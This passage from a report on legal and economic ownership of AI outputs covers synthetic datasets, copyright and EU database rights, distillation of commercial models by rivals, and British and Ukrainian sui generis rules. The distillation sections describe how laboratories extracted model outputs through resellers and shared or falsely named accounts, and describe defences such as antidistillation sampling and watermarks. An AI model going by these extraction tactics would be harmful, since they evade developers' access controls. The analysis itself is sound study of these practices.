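"A Single Piece of American Cheese" is a better precedent for a dataset than *Zarya* because it had only AI-generated material, while *Zarya* included text that a person wrote. Kent Keirsey, chief executive of the AI image company Invoke, generated a picture of a face in stained glass. He then edited it by inpainting, which meant marking parts of the picture, having the model fill each part again, and picking from the results. He made roughly 35 such edits, according to PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025). Patry's *Cheese and AI* (2025) puts the time at ten minutes.

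The U.S. Copyright Office refused to register the picture in August 2024, but registered it on January 30, 2025, after Keirsey compared his work to a collage and supplied a video of the whole process. Invoke says it claimed copyright only in the selection, coordination and arrangement of the parts, not in the parts themselves. Winshel (2025), in *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork*, observes that the final picture doesn't differ markedly from the first output and concludes that the bar for registration is not high.

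The Copyright Office doesn't count picking one output from many as authorship, and it generally won't register a collection of only two or three items. Winshel adds that the strength of a copyright based on selection will become clear only when an owner like Keirsey sues a copier.

Thin copyright probably protects a picture better than a dataset. People usually copy a picture whole, and anyone who copies all of Keirsey's picture also copies his arrangement. But a developer can train on half a dataset, or on a fifth of it mixed with other data, and still get much of the benefit.

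### What a copyist may take in the United States

The firm's copyright depends on who made the selection and how. Software did the first round, and choices made by software, like text written by software, don't count as human authorship. The engineers decided how to score the pairs, but a scoring method is a procedure, and copyright doesn't cover procedures.

The experts are human, but they kept every correct pair, so a second team with the same instructions would have kept nearly the same 20,000. The Supreme Court denied copyright to selections "so mechanical or routine as to require no creativity whatsoever", and a copier would argue that checking for errors is that kind of selection. The experts might therefore get no copyright for 2,500 hours of work, even though Keirsey got a registration for ten minutes of choices.

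The firm could improve its position by having an editor choose 20,000 pairs from a larger number of correct ones, based on their range of subjects, difficulty and tone. Because she would be exercising taste, the firm could probably claim a thin copyright in her selection. Keirsey's video suggests that the firm should also record how she chose. A copyist could still take any pair, or several thousand, as long as he didn't reproduce her selection. If he took all 20,000 and only changed their order, a court could well find that he had copied her selection.

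Even copyright in every pair would give the firm only limited protection. A copyist could ask a model to reword all 20,000 for perhaps $200, and copyright doesn't protect the medical facts in the answers. Experiments by Niklaus and colleagues showed that rewritten text trains models well, so the reworded pairs would keep most of their value.

### Creating or verifying in the European Union

A European firm could also try the EU's database right, which rewards investment. The firm's collection would meet the definition of a database, which covers any collection whose items keep their value when separated and can be found individually. The hard question is whether the firm spent its $130,000 on an activity that the right rewards.

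Since the horse-racing ruling of 2004, money spent on creating data hasn't counted toward the EU's database right, so the $10,000 for generating the pairs is almost certainly excluded. But according to a press release the European Court of Justice issued the same day, a company that creates its own contents can still qualify if it made a separate, substantial investment in collecting, verifying or presenting them. The $120,000 for the experts' work is far above the €4,000 that Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted as sufficient, so the outcome depends on whether that work was separate from creating the pairs.

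The British Horseracing Board case counts against the firm, because the Court treated the Board's checks on horses, owners and jockeys as part of creating its lists. *The Legal Protection of Databases* (Gönül, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, concludes that checking data one has created oneself is inseparable from creating it. On that reading, the experts' work was part of creating the firm's data.

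The firm has the better argument, because checking the pairs looks much more like verifying existing material than like drawing up a race. The pairs existed in full before any expert read one. A racing authority's list of runners is correct because the authority decides which horses run, whereas a model's answer about the dose of a drug is right or wrong whatever the firm says, so the expert has to compare it with the medical literature.

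Other readings of the rule focus on the AI system. A presentation to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts the money spent on an AI system, and the processing time and energy it uses, as investment in creating data. Burdese's *AI-Generated Database* starts from the European Commission's 2018 position that the right doesn't apply broadly to the data economy, including AI. An expert's working hours are neither computing power nor a by-product of it, so the firm still has an argument for protection.

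The firm could also buy the raw pairs from another company and have its own experts check them. It would then be collecting existing material, and the purchase price might count too. The Court's distinction seems to make the right depend on whether the firm generated the pairs or bought them, which would be an odd way to encourage checking.

If the checking counts, the right is much stronger than thin copyright. Courts judge whether a part is substantial by the number of items or the investment behind them. If half of the $120,000 went on 2,000 medical pairs, a copyist who took only those would take 10% of the pairs but half of the investment. Taking 50 pairs a day for 400 days wouldn't avoid the right, because it covers repeated small extractions that add up to the whole and seriously harm the maker's investment. Rewording the pairs might not avoid it either, since the Court held in 2008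 that data can be extracted without mechanical copying.

| What the copyist takes | US, if the experts kept every correct pair | US, if an editor chose creatively | EU, if the checking counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ordinary pairs | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| 8,000 pairs, mixed with others | Lawful | Probably lawful | Risky |
| All 20,000, in a new order | Probably lawful | Probably infringes | Infringes |

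An AI developer may have a further defense in Europe. Gönül describes the text and data mining exceptions that the EU adopted in 2019. One of them lets anyone with lawful access copy material to analyze it by computer unless the owner has opted out, so a firm that sells training data would have to opt out and then sell permission.

### Selling data that nobody owns

Most sellers will not want to rely on these arguments, so they use contracts. The customer promises not to pass the data on, and often to use it only for its own models. In the consultation for the European Commission's 2018 evaluation, 83.3% of respondents in IT services agreed that national contract law gave them more certainty than the database right, while 78.6% of publishers disagreed, though both figures rest on few replies. The difference may reflect the number of customers, since a publisher can't monitor thousands of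 readers. A seller of training data may have only ten customers to monitor.

Rural's trick of planting invented subscribers is more useful to a seller who has contracts with its customers. If the seller puts a different set of 20 harmless invented pairs in each customer's copy and one set turns up online, it knows which customer to sue. It still has no claim against a stranger who downloads the leaked copy.

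An example shows how much that gap matters. Suppose ten developers would each pay $30,000 for the 20,000 pairs, the firm sells to them one after another, and nobody pays once the data has leaked. With no leaks, the firm earns $300,000. If each sale carries a 10% chance of a leak, its expected revenue is about $195,000, which covers its cost of $130,000. At 25%, expected revenue falls to about $113,000, and the firm would do better not to make the data. The firm breaks even at a leak risk of about 21% per sale. A right against strangers would matter most to a firm facing a higher risk than that, provided it could find the people using the leaked copy.

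A seller who fears leaks can deliver the data privately to one customer, but that customer has to cover the whole $130,000, which ten customers could have split at $13,000 each. This prices out smaller developers, and two large ones may each pay experts to check nearly the same answers. The seller can also keep the data on its own servers and let customers' training software read it in batches, but software that can read the data can usually save it too. Monthly updates with new and harder questions work better because they make last month's leaked copy worth less, especially to a developer whose rivals have already trained on it.

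These methods leave little room for resale. A developer that has finished training can't sell its copy to a start-up, as it could sell a used server. Outsiders also can't inspect the data for errors. More than half of the database users who answered the Commission's survey called contracts an important barrier to access, and secret delivery restricts access even more.

A seller can't charge much more for a collection than the customer would spend making it. A developer with its own experts could make this one for $130,000, and that cost falls every year as better models get more of the 30,000 answers right. It can also be unclear whether the seller owns the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most commercial model providers forbid customers to train competing models on outputs, and advises developers to check the license of the model that generated the data as carefully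 as the license of any human data it replaces.

### Datasets that anyone may download

Plenty of synthetic data is free. The Stanford researchers published their 52,000 examples. In 2024 Hugging Face released Cosmopedia, a collection of more than 30 million textbooks, stories and articles written by an openly available model. Generating it took more than 10,000 hours on high-end chips, which would cost perhaps $25,000 at $2.50 an hour. PleIAs released SYNTH, which allowed Niklaus and colleagues to test it against other data.

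These organizations could benefit from the data without selling it. Hugging Face earns money from companies that use its platform, and researchers want others to use and cite their work. Copyright would add little to either motive. Open release is common when most of the cost is computing and the publisher gains from attention. It is much less likely for the 20,000 expert-checked pairs, unless a government or foundation pays.

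Lack of ownership also weakens the conditions that publishers attach to free data. The Stanford researchers released their examples under a Creative Commons license that allows only non-commercial use. The license permits what copyright would otherwise forbid, and under its own terms, nobody has to follow it for material that copyright doesn't protect. If nobody owns the examples, a company may be able to use them commercially. The same applies to conditions that require users to credit the source or share their improvements. A publisher who wants to enforce such terms has to make people accept a contract before they download, which makes the data less open.

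### What developers pay for human work

Prices for human data vary much more. Reuters reported in April 2024 that the picture company Freepik had licensed most of its 200 million images to two technology companies for 2 to 4 cents each. Later that year HarperCollins offered a three-year license for some of its books at $5,000 a title, with half going to the author. Reddit told investors in 2024 that its data licenses were worth $203 million over two to three years.

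*Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Anthropic settled a lawsuit over pirated books for about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a work. The sum reflects how the company obtained the books, not what a license would have cost, since the judge thought that training itself could be fair use. The settlement still gives developers a reason to pay for human work or generate synthetic data, which avoids some of the legal risk of collecting text from the internet.

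The cheapest human-made pictures cost about as much as AI-generated ones. DreamUp, an image generator, charged less than 10 cents a prompt on average and could make three pictures in a minute. When both kinds cost a few cents, the developer chooses the better data. But a new novel or an expert's answer costs more from a person than from an AI.

### Artists who stopped posting

The launch of DreamUp also let researchers test how artists respond when a platform trains AI on their work. The art website DeviantArt introduced it on November 11, 2022, and by default added every picture on the site to its training data. Artists protested, and two days later the site changed the default. Lin (2024), in *Hiding From Generative AI*, followed 6,835 artists whose work the site had featured on its daily page. She compared digital artists, whose work a generator can imitate, with people who make jewelry,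 dolls and woodwork. Among artists who didn't use AI, the digital artists published 21% fewer works a month than expected from the comparison.

Other image generators had become widely available in the previous four months, so some digital artists may have had less reason to draw. Lin checked this with 1,467 artists who also posted on Instagram. The digital artists did not post less there, which suggests that they were still making art but keeping it off DeviantArt. They weren't holding back only their best pieces, because works they posted on both sites had always drawn more likes and comments on Instagram than works they posted only there, and the difference didn't change.

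About 11% of the artists started using AI, and those already on the site published 55% to 60% more pictures. The extra pictures filled some of the gap on the site, but they aren't a replacement if a developer wants human work.

Lin cites two studies with larger effects. Huang, Fu and Ghose found that artists on the Chinese platform LOFTER published 40% to 50% less after it introduced an image generator, and that they didn't return to their old rate after the platform removed the generator. Peukert and colleagues studied a stock picture website that released 25,000 images for AI research. Photographers whose pictures were released cut their uploads by 40%, and professionals cut theirs more than the others.

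All three groups were reacting to a platform's use of their work, mostly without their consent, and not to the rule on who owns AI outputs. Their withdrawal makes human work scarcer where developers used to collect it for free, even if people still make as much of it.

### One large buyer

Training data has only a few large buyers, so scarcity may not raise its price as it normally would. For the same reason, a dominant AI company in *Market Design for AI* underpays creators even when they own their work. The company sets its terms first, and creators then decide how much effort to make.

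Suppose a photographer can improve a set of pictures point by point. The first point of quality costs her $1 of effort, the second $2, and so on up to the tenth, and each point is worth $10 to an AI company. All ten points are worth adding, since even the tenth costs no more than it is worth. But if the company has no rivals and pays the same price for every point, it makes the most money by paying $5. She then stops at five points, and the company makes $25. At $6 she would add a sixth point, but the company would make only $24. The set therefore ends up with five points of quality when it should have ten.

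The intermediary that Dai and his co-authors propose would avoid this with a two-part payment. The company could pay the photographer $10 a point minus a flat $25, and it would still make $25 however good the pictures were. She would go on to ten points, which cost her $55, and keep $20 instead of the $10 she had before.

Dai and his co-authors call the larger shortfall for the most original creators the "originality penalty". It arises because creative works resemble one another, so a company that buys one photographer's typical sunset also learns something about everyone else's. If Dai and his co-authors are right, developers can be short of original work and still not pay enough for anyone to make more of it.

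### Dearer experts, cheaper everything else

Synthetic data is replacing ordinary human data. Nobody needs to commission 30 million simple textbooks or pay much for another picture of a tennis ball. Synthetic data replaces far less of the human work that gives a model new information or catches its mistakes. In the firm's dataset, the machine wrote every word, yet 92% of the money went to people. If generating the pairs became ten times cheaper, the total cost would fall only from $130,000 to $121,000.

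Developers also still pay for human judgment. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, had more than $1 billion in revenue the year before, when synthetic data was already common. Demand for this work could fall as models learn to check their own outputs, and software already does much of the checking in mathematics and programming. Demand should last longer in medicine or law, where someone has to judge whether an answer is right.

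The lack of copyright in AI outputs adds only a little to either trend. It makes synthetic data slightly cheaper, because a developer can train on unowned outputs it finds online without asking their maker. But generating new data costs only a cent a pair, so if every output had an owner, developers would mostly generate their own. The artists who left DeviantArt would have had the same reason to leave if AI outputs were owned.

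The law could make more difference to the supply of checked data. Without rights against third parties, the firm sells its 20,000 pairs to one customer for $130,000 or more, and the next developer pays other experts to read much the same answers. This is a real drawback of denying protection, and it mostly affects developers too small to commission their own data.

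## How do AI developers keep rivals from training on outputs they do not own?

The firm that sells checked questions has only ten customers to watch. The developer of a popular AI model sells answers to millions of people, and any of them can save the answers and train another model on them. Engineers call this distillation, and they call the stronger model the teacher and the new one the student. According to *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026), distillation lets small, cheap models perform well without the computing cost of training from scratch.

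A company that wants to distill a model sends it thousands of prompts, throws out the poor answers, and trains its own model to imitate the rest. It may not need many answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. Another OpenAI model translated them, and the researchers used the resulting 10,750 examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

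The student has to be a working model already, and it won't learn everything the teacher can do. But distillation can save a rival much of the research that made the teacher good. Variant's *License to Distill* quotes a complaint by Anthropic that competitors can acquire capabilities this way "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost". Distillation may therefore reduce what developers earn from training a model.

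### What a distilled rival does to the leader

Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a leading developer and a rival that buys the leader's answers at the ordinary price. After training on n tokens (words or pieces of words), the rival's model has quality

Q − k/nᵗ

where Q is the best quality it can reach, always below the leader's. The numbers k and t describe how efficiently it learns. If t is ½, four times as much text halves the remaining distance to Q. Each user picks the model that gives her the most value for its price, or neither.

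Suppose 1,000 people would each pay up to some amount for the leader's model, and these amounts are spread evenly between $0 and $100 a month. A distilled model is worth 60% as much to each of them, and running either model costs nothing. In the table, the users' gain is the most subscribers would have paid minus what they do pay.

| | Leader's price | Rival's price | Leader's monthly revenue | Subscribers to either | Users' gain |
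|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rival | $50 | – | $25,000 | 500 | $12,500 |
| Rival enters, leader keeps its price | $50 | $15 | $6,250 | 750 | $17,200 |
| Both adjust until neither wants to change | $23.50 | $7 | $13,800 | 880 | $30,300 |

Sen and colleagues hold the leader's price fixed, as in the second row. The third row is more realistic because a leader that lost three-quarters of its revenue would cut its price.

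If developing the model costs $10,000 a month, the leader covers its costs in the third row, and users gain more than twice as much as without the rival. If it costs $20,000, a leader that expects a distilled rival won't develop the model, and users get nothing. This is the same trade-off as with the mushroom guide, where exclusivity helped only over a middle range of costs. The example probably overstates the effect of distillation, since a rival that couldn't distill might still enter with a weaker model. The leader also earns a little by selling the rival the outputs it trains on.

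### What the terms forbid

Developers try to stop rivals from training on their models' outputs mainly through their terms of use. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, compared the terms of the main companies. OpenAI told users not to develop "models that compete with OpenAI" from its outputs. Microsoft more broadly banned using outputs to create, train or improve any other AI service. Meta barred people from using the outputs of Llama 2, a model anyone could download, to improve other language models. It dropped that rule for Llama 3.1 and instead required developers to put "Llama" at the start of a derived model's name.

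OpenAI and Anthropic still restrict competing use of outputs, according to AsiaOne, though OpenAI allows exceptions and Anthropic can give permission. Both also assign whatever rights they have in an output to the user, so users may own answers that they have promised not to use to train a rival model.

### Why the terms are hard to enforce

Peter Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that courts would enforce these bans. Their first reason is that a developer with no copyright in its outputs can't sue for infringement when someone breaks its conditions, just as the publishers of free datasets can't. They also think that model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned, probably have no copyright, because an automated process sets them. Meta sent takedown notices to websites that hosted unofficial copies of its first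 Llama model, but gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices.

That leaves contract, which binds only people who agreed to it. American courts generally accept that someone who uses a website after seeing a clear link to its terms has agreed to them. But in 2024 a federal court in California held that Meta's terms did not stop the company Bright Data from collecting public Facebook and Instagram pages without logging in. Developers also let users share their outputs, so a rival that has agreed to nothing can download answers that users post online. People paid to write training examples sometimes secretly paste in a model's answers, so the company paying them can train on another model's outputs without knowing it.

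The next obstacle is preemption. The federal Copyright Act overrides state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright, and contract law is state law. Courts disagree about how this applies to contracts. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the license on a CD-ROM of phone listings, even though the listings had no copyright protection after the *Feist* ruling. It reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, whereas copyright binds everyone. Many courts have followed that decision.

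The federal appeals court in New York took the opposite view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans write down song lyrics, sued Google for displaying its transcriptions in breach of the site's terms. Genius didn't own the lyrics, and the court held that the site's contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost the same situation as distillation.

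In 2024 Judge William Alsup, in California, rejected a similar claim by the social network X against Bright Data for copying its users' posts. He found that the claim would frustrate what Congress intended in three ways. X had only a non-exclusive license to the posts, so it had no right to keep others from using them. Its terms would have taken away the public's right to make fair use, and would have restricted material that copyright leaves free, such as user names and counts of likes. Henderson and Lemley argue that each point applies to a developer that disclaims ownership of outputs, trains on other people's work as fair use, and then forbids others to train on the results.

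The comparison with X is less convincing for large corporate customers. Alsup stressed that he was judging standard terms covering hundreds of millions of people, not a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. A developer that negotiates a contract with a large customer is in a stronger position than one that relies on a link at the bottom of a chat page.

Developers might also face problems under competition law. Courts are often hostile to agreements between competitors not to compete, and a promise not to build a rival model closely resembles such an agreement.

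A developer that proved a breach would still have to prove its loss. The rival may have paid the normal price for every answer, so the developer would have to show how many sales it lost because its answers improved the rival's model, and how many it lost because of the rival's own engineers and data. Alsup found that X couldn't show that the copying of posts it didn't own had harmed it.

When Henderson and Lemley wrote, no developer had sued to enforce these terms, although some had suspended accounts. They suspect that developers are also wary of winning, because a win would give every website owner an argument to use against companies that collect training data from the web.

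### What developers can say in reply

The ruling that helps developers most came in Reddit's suit against Anthropic for training AI models on content that Reddit's users wrote. In 2026 a federal court in the same California district as Alsup held that copyright law did not preempt Reddit's claims, which included breach of contract and unfair competition, and sent the case back to state court. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted* attributes the result largely to Reddit's user agreement and its technical safeguards. If other courts agree, a developer could use the same reasoning against a distiller, though Reddit still has to prove its claims.

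A negotiated license avoids some of these difficulties. The legal publisher Fastcase licensed data to Alexi, which uses AI to write legal research memos, then ended the license and sued for breach of contract and misuse of trade secrets. According to Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025), Alexi replied that the agreement allowed what it had done and asked the court in December 2025 to restore its access. The parties disagree about the terms of the agreement, but not about whether it existed.

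Trade secret law could in principle protect what makes a model good, but it lets people take apart a product they obtained lawfully. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026) adds that the law has never required this work to be difficult or expensive, so using AI to do it makes no difference. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* gives the developers' counterargument, which is that someone who takes apart a finished product already has the whole thing, whereas a developer has deliberately kept its model on its own servers and sold only answers. On this view, distillation extracts something the developer never released.

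The trade secret argument is strongest against a rival who lied to get access, because American law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to learn a secret. It is weaker against a paying customer, who can reply that an answer stops being secret once the developer sells it to her.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law, has similar limits. The Supreme Court held in 2021 that a person with lawful access to a computer doesn't break this law just by using it for a forbidden purpose. A customer who trains a model on answers she was entitled to receive therefore probably doesn't break it either. Someone who opens accounts under false names after the developer has blocked her is more likely to be liable. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) describes the law's application to attacks on AI models as a significant open question.

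Federal law also prohibits breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, but this does little for developers whose outputs have no copyright. The law doesn't cover mere requests either. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) reports a December 2025 decision that ignoring robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask automated programs to stay away, does not count as breaking a lock.

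### The dispute with Chinese laboratories

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude on an industrial scale. In September, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused the six companies of taking billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge, and called distillation the core of the companies' strategy.

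According to the agencies, the companies shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and reached American models through "transfer stations", unofficial resellers that get around regional restrictions. This is an example of the weakness Henderson and Lemley describe in contracts. A laboratory that buys answers from a reseller may never have accepted the developer's terms, and the reseller may be hard to find.

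In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but those two came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates but not for the R1 it released in January 2025.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. That is fair if they mean what American companies spent to make the answers good. Including the purchase price of the data would have changed the figure very little, since ten billion tokens cost $150,000 at $15 per million.

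Chinese officials had already defended distillation at talks with the US Commerce Department in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that they called it a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no firm commitment. The American agencies also accept that distillation can be legitimate, so the disagreement is mostly about how the companies got access and how much they took. In its documents, the Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers but doesn't instruct companies to use American models.

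Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and counting tokens can't settle the question. DeepSeek reported training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so a few billion distilled tokens would be a few hundredths of a percent of the total. But companies use distilled text late in training, when a small number of good examples can change a model's behavior considerably, as the Shanghai researchers' 10,750 examples suggest.

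A better test would be whether Chinese models fall further behind as American developers tighten their defenses. Even that would be hard to interpret, because the US government is also restricting sales of advanced chips to China.

### Defenses that don't need a property right

Most of these defenses control access to the model. Developers check who opens an account, refuse customers from certain countries, limit how much each account can use, and look for groups of accounts that behave alike. The American agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use the maximum allowed, and for subscriptions used to generate far more text than one person could need. They also want developers, cloud companies and resellers to share information, because a distiller that splits its requests among several of them may look ordinary to each.

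Developers can also hide the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. A rival's model learns more from training on this reasoning than on the answers alone, so developers often show customers only a summary of it. Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI threatened in 2024 to ban users who tried to make a model reveal its hidden reasoning.

Developers can also change the answers themselves. A model picks each word according to a set of probabilities, and *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to adjust those probabilities so that a rival model trained on the answers learns less from them. The paper presents this as a proof of concept. Developers can add a watermark too, which the rival model may pick up in training, revealing where its training data came from. Sen and colleagues cite research showing that the rival developer can remove such marks before or after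 training.

The most complete defense is for a developer to keep its best model inside the company and sell a weaker one. The developer gives up the income from selling its best model, so this makes sense mainly when it gains a lot from using that model internally, for example in its own research.

Pricing can help too. In Sen and colleagues' model, the leader can distill its own model and sell the cheaper version, which leaves the rival less of the market and may drive it out. This works only if the leader can launch the cheaper version at low cost. Raising the price of the original doesn't always discourage distillation. If the price is low, a small increase leads the rival to distill more, because the higher price makes a bigger investment in quality worthwhile.

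### What the defenses cost other people

Customers can't check reasoning they can't see. If a model gives an engineer a wrong answer about the strength of a beam, a short summary of its reasoning may not show whether it misread her question or made an arithmetic mistake. Hiding the reasoning also deprives researchers of evidence about how models go wrong.

The agencies suggest that developers "subtly alter" responses to suspected distillers. For an honest customer flagged by mistake, this could be worse than a suspended account, because the customer wouldn't know to complain. Suppose a developer has a million business customers, 50 of whom are distilling. If its software catches all 50 but wrongly flags one honest customer in a thousand, about 1,000 honest businesses would get worse answers than they paid for.

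Regional limits do the most harm to people who obey them, such as a student in a blocked country, while a well-funded laboratory can get around them by buying access from a reseller. Account checks also reduce customers' privacy, since the developer has to look at what they ask.

Terms can frighten researchers even if a court would never enforce them. Henderson and Lemley describe a clause in which Midjourney threatened to "come find You and collect that money" from users whose copyright infringement cost it money. Researchers were then testing whether image generators reproduced copyrighted pictures, and Midjourney removed the clause after they complained. The American hacking law has no exemption for research. The risk of prosecution under it has fallen since 2021, but contract claims have partly taken its place.

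### The case for letting rivals learn

Henderson and Lemley are glad that the bans on competition are weak. They see some hypocrisy in developers who defend training on the public's work and then forbid others to train on theirs, and they worry about a few companies controlling AI. In the example of the two models, users gained most when the rival entered and the leader had to respond, which supports their view on prices. Distillation also produces small models that a factory or a hospital can run on its own computers.

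Stronger penalties would have the opposite effect. House lawmakers introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act in April 2026 (*Hiding in Plain Sight*, 2026). Sen and colleagues find that a large enough penalty will always stop distillation if the developer can detect it reliably. The developer then faces no rival and charges the monopoly price, so the users in the example would again gain $12,500.

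This argument holds only as long as someone still pays to train the teachers. American developers have kept investing enormous sums while rivals distilled their models, so distillation has evidently not removed the incentive, though they might have invested even more without it. Developers also earn most from a new model while it is ahead, and rivals can distill it only after its release. If distillation becomes faster, that head start will shrink. The Shanghai researchers also warned that companies that rely too much on distillation may stop doing original work and depend on whoever makes the next breakthrough.

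### Why copyright for users would not help developers

If Congress gave users the copyright in whatever they generate, a laboratory that sent 100,000 prompts to a competing developer's model would own the answers it wanted to train on, because it would be the user. The developer could still sue only for breach of contract. Other users might be able to sue a laboratory that collected their published answers from the web, but the right to sue and any damages would belong to those users, not the developer.

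A developer could write terms that assign the copyright in outputs back to itself. Its customers would then not own the advertisement or computer program they had paid for, and many would switch to a competitor that let them keep the copyright.

Owning the copyright in outputs could help developers stop rivals from training on them, as a case about human writing shows. Ross Intelligence trained a legal research tool on headnotes, the short summaries of court rulings that Thomson Reuters sells and holds the copyright in. In February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled against Ross, in what Insurance Journal (2025) calls the first American ruling on fair use in the AI litigation. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), the main reason was that Ross was building a substitute for Thomson Reuters' own product. A chatbot trained on the outputs of a rival's chatbot is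 also a substitute for it.

Some developers have terms that would let them use such a right. In 2024, Anthropic's terms assigned outputs to the user only "subject to your compliance" with the rest of the terms. If the law made the developer the first owner, a distiller who broke the ban on competing use might never receive the copyright. Anthropic could then sue the distiller for infringement, as well as any third party who had copied the outputs from the distiller.

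Even then, the developer would have to persuade a judge that training on its outputs was not fair use, after arguing that its own training on other people's books was. A rival could also get around the copyright by rewording the answers, as with the 20,000 medical and science questions.

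## Would a special right for AI outputs work better?

Ordinary copyright would give an AI output the same long term and broad coverage as a novel. A legislature that creates a special (sui generis) right can instead choose who holds it, what it covers and how long it lasts. The British government now wants to repeal its special rule for works with no human author, and Ukrainian courts have yet to apply their country's.

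### Britain's rule for computer-generated works

Section 9(3) of Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works that a computer generates without a human author. The law treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author, and the copyright lasts 50 years from the end of the year in which the computer made the work.

For an AI-generated picture, the developer arranged the model and the user arranged the prompt. The law firm RPC's note *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* expects that in most cases the author will be the person who enters the prompt. But in the best-known British case on the rule, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the judge held that the author of the images in a video game of pool was the person who had designed the game, not the player whose shots produced them. A court might well decide differently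 about AI, because a player chooses among shots the designer foresaw, while a user can ask a model for something its developer never imagined.

The rule also seems to contradict itself. It applies only to original works, and British courts now call a work original if it expresses its author's own creative choices. A work with no human author can hardly do that. The UK Government thinks a court is unlikely to conclude that the rule never applies, because Parliament clearly meant it to have some effect. It is still unclear what kind of work could be original without a human author.

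In its 2024–25 consultation on copyright and AI, the government asked whether to keep the rule, clarify it or remove it. Fewer than half of the respondents answered these questions. Of those who answered in the online survey, 78% opposed keeping the rule, many because they feared a flood of AI material competing with human work. The creative industries supplied many of the replies, so that figure is a poor measure of wider opinion. It matters more that so few people defended the rule. Some respondents had never used it, and OpenAI said repeal would not affect it because it claims no copyright in outputs. About a third of respondents answered a question about how repeal would affect their own organization. Of those, 41% expected harm, but their written comments were mostly about confusion.

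In March 2026 the British government reported minimal evidence that anyone used the protection and proposed to remove it, while keeping copyright for works that people make with AI's help. The European Commission had earlier kept its database right even though nobody had shown that it worked. Britain's choice was easier because hardly any business depended on the rule.

Repeal would leave some purely AI-made material protected. British law gives the producers of sound recordings, films and broadcasts a separate copyright, known as a related right, that rewards investment and requires no creativity. A recording of birdsong qualifies, and so does one that an AI model generates. The right covers the recording but not the tune, so a singer may record her own version of an AI song without infringing it. AI music in Britain therefore already has something like the narrow right that some scholars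 want for all AI outputs, except that it lasts at least 50 years.

### Ukraine's 25-year right

Article 33 of Ukraine's copyright law, in force since January 2023, created the first special (sui generis) right for AI outputs. According to the English text on WIPO Lex, a database of national laws, it covers any object that a computer program forms without a person's direct participation, if the object differs from similar existing ones. The right begins when the program generates the object and lasts 25 years from the following January. The holder can forbid copying and adaptation, as a copyright owner can, but has no right to be credited.

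Under the law, either the program's owners or its lawful users can hold the right, and they can agree on something else. A practitioner's article from the legal publisher Chambers (2026) describes the problems that arise without an agreement. If one company develops a model, a second licenses it, and an employee writes the prompt, all of them have some claim, and the law doesn't rank the claims. An employer automatically owns the code its programmers write, but that rule doesn't mention generated objects. If an AI assistant produced 40% of a programmer's code through her own account, she might claim that part when she leaves. The article advises companies to cover generated material separately in every contract. Companies that use AI therefore have more contracts to rewrite, though there is no known case of anyone using the right to stop a copyist.

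The holder must also have respected the rights in any works used to generate the object. The IPKat's *Ukrainian IP Office registers works incorporating AI-generated content* (2024), a post on an intellectual property blog, interprets this to include the works used to train the model. A user can't prove that, because only the developer knows what it trained on. Ukrainian law also has no exception that clearly lets companies train on copyrighted works. A user who sues a copyist could therefore lose because of how the developer trained the model. If courts enforced the condition strictly, users would have reason to choose models trained on licensed material.

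The test of difference is also loose. *Sui generis protection of AI-generated outputs in Ukraine* (Shtefan, 2025) describes asking an image generator for a Mona Lisa with white hair. The generator also changed her nose, cheeks and chin. The picture therefore differs from Leonardo's, but it is hard to see why anyone should own it for 25 years. The paper also points out that Ukrainian law does not protect an ordinary phone directory or bus timetable compiled by a person, but would protect one generated by an AI model.

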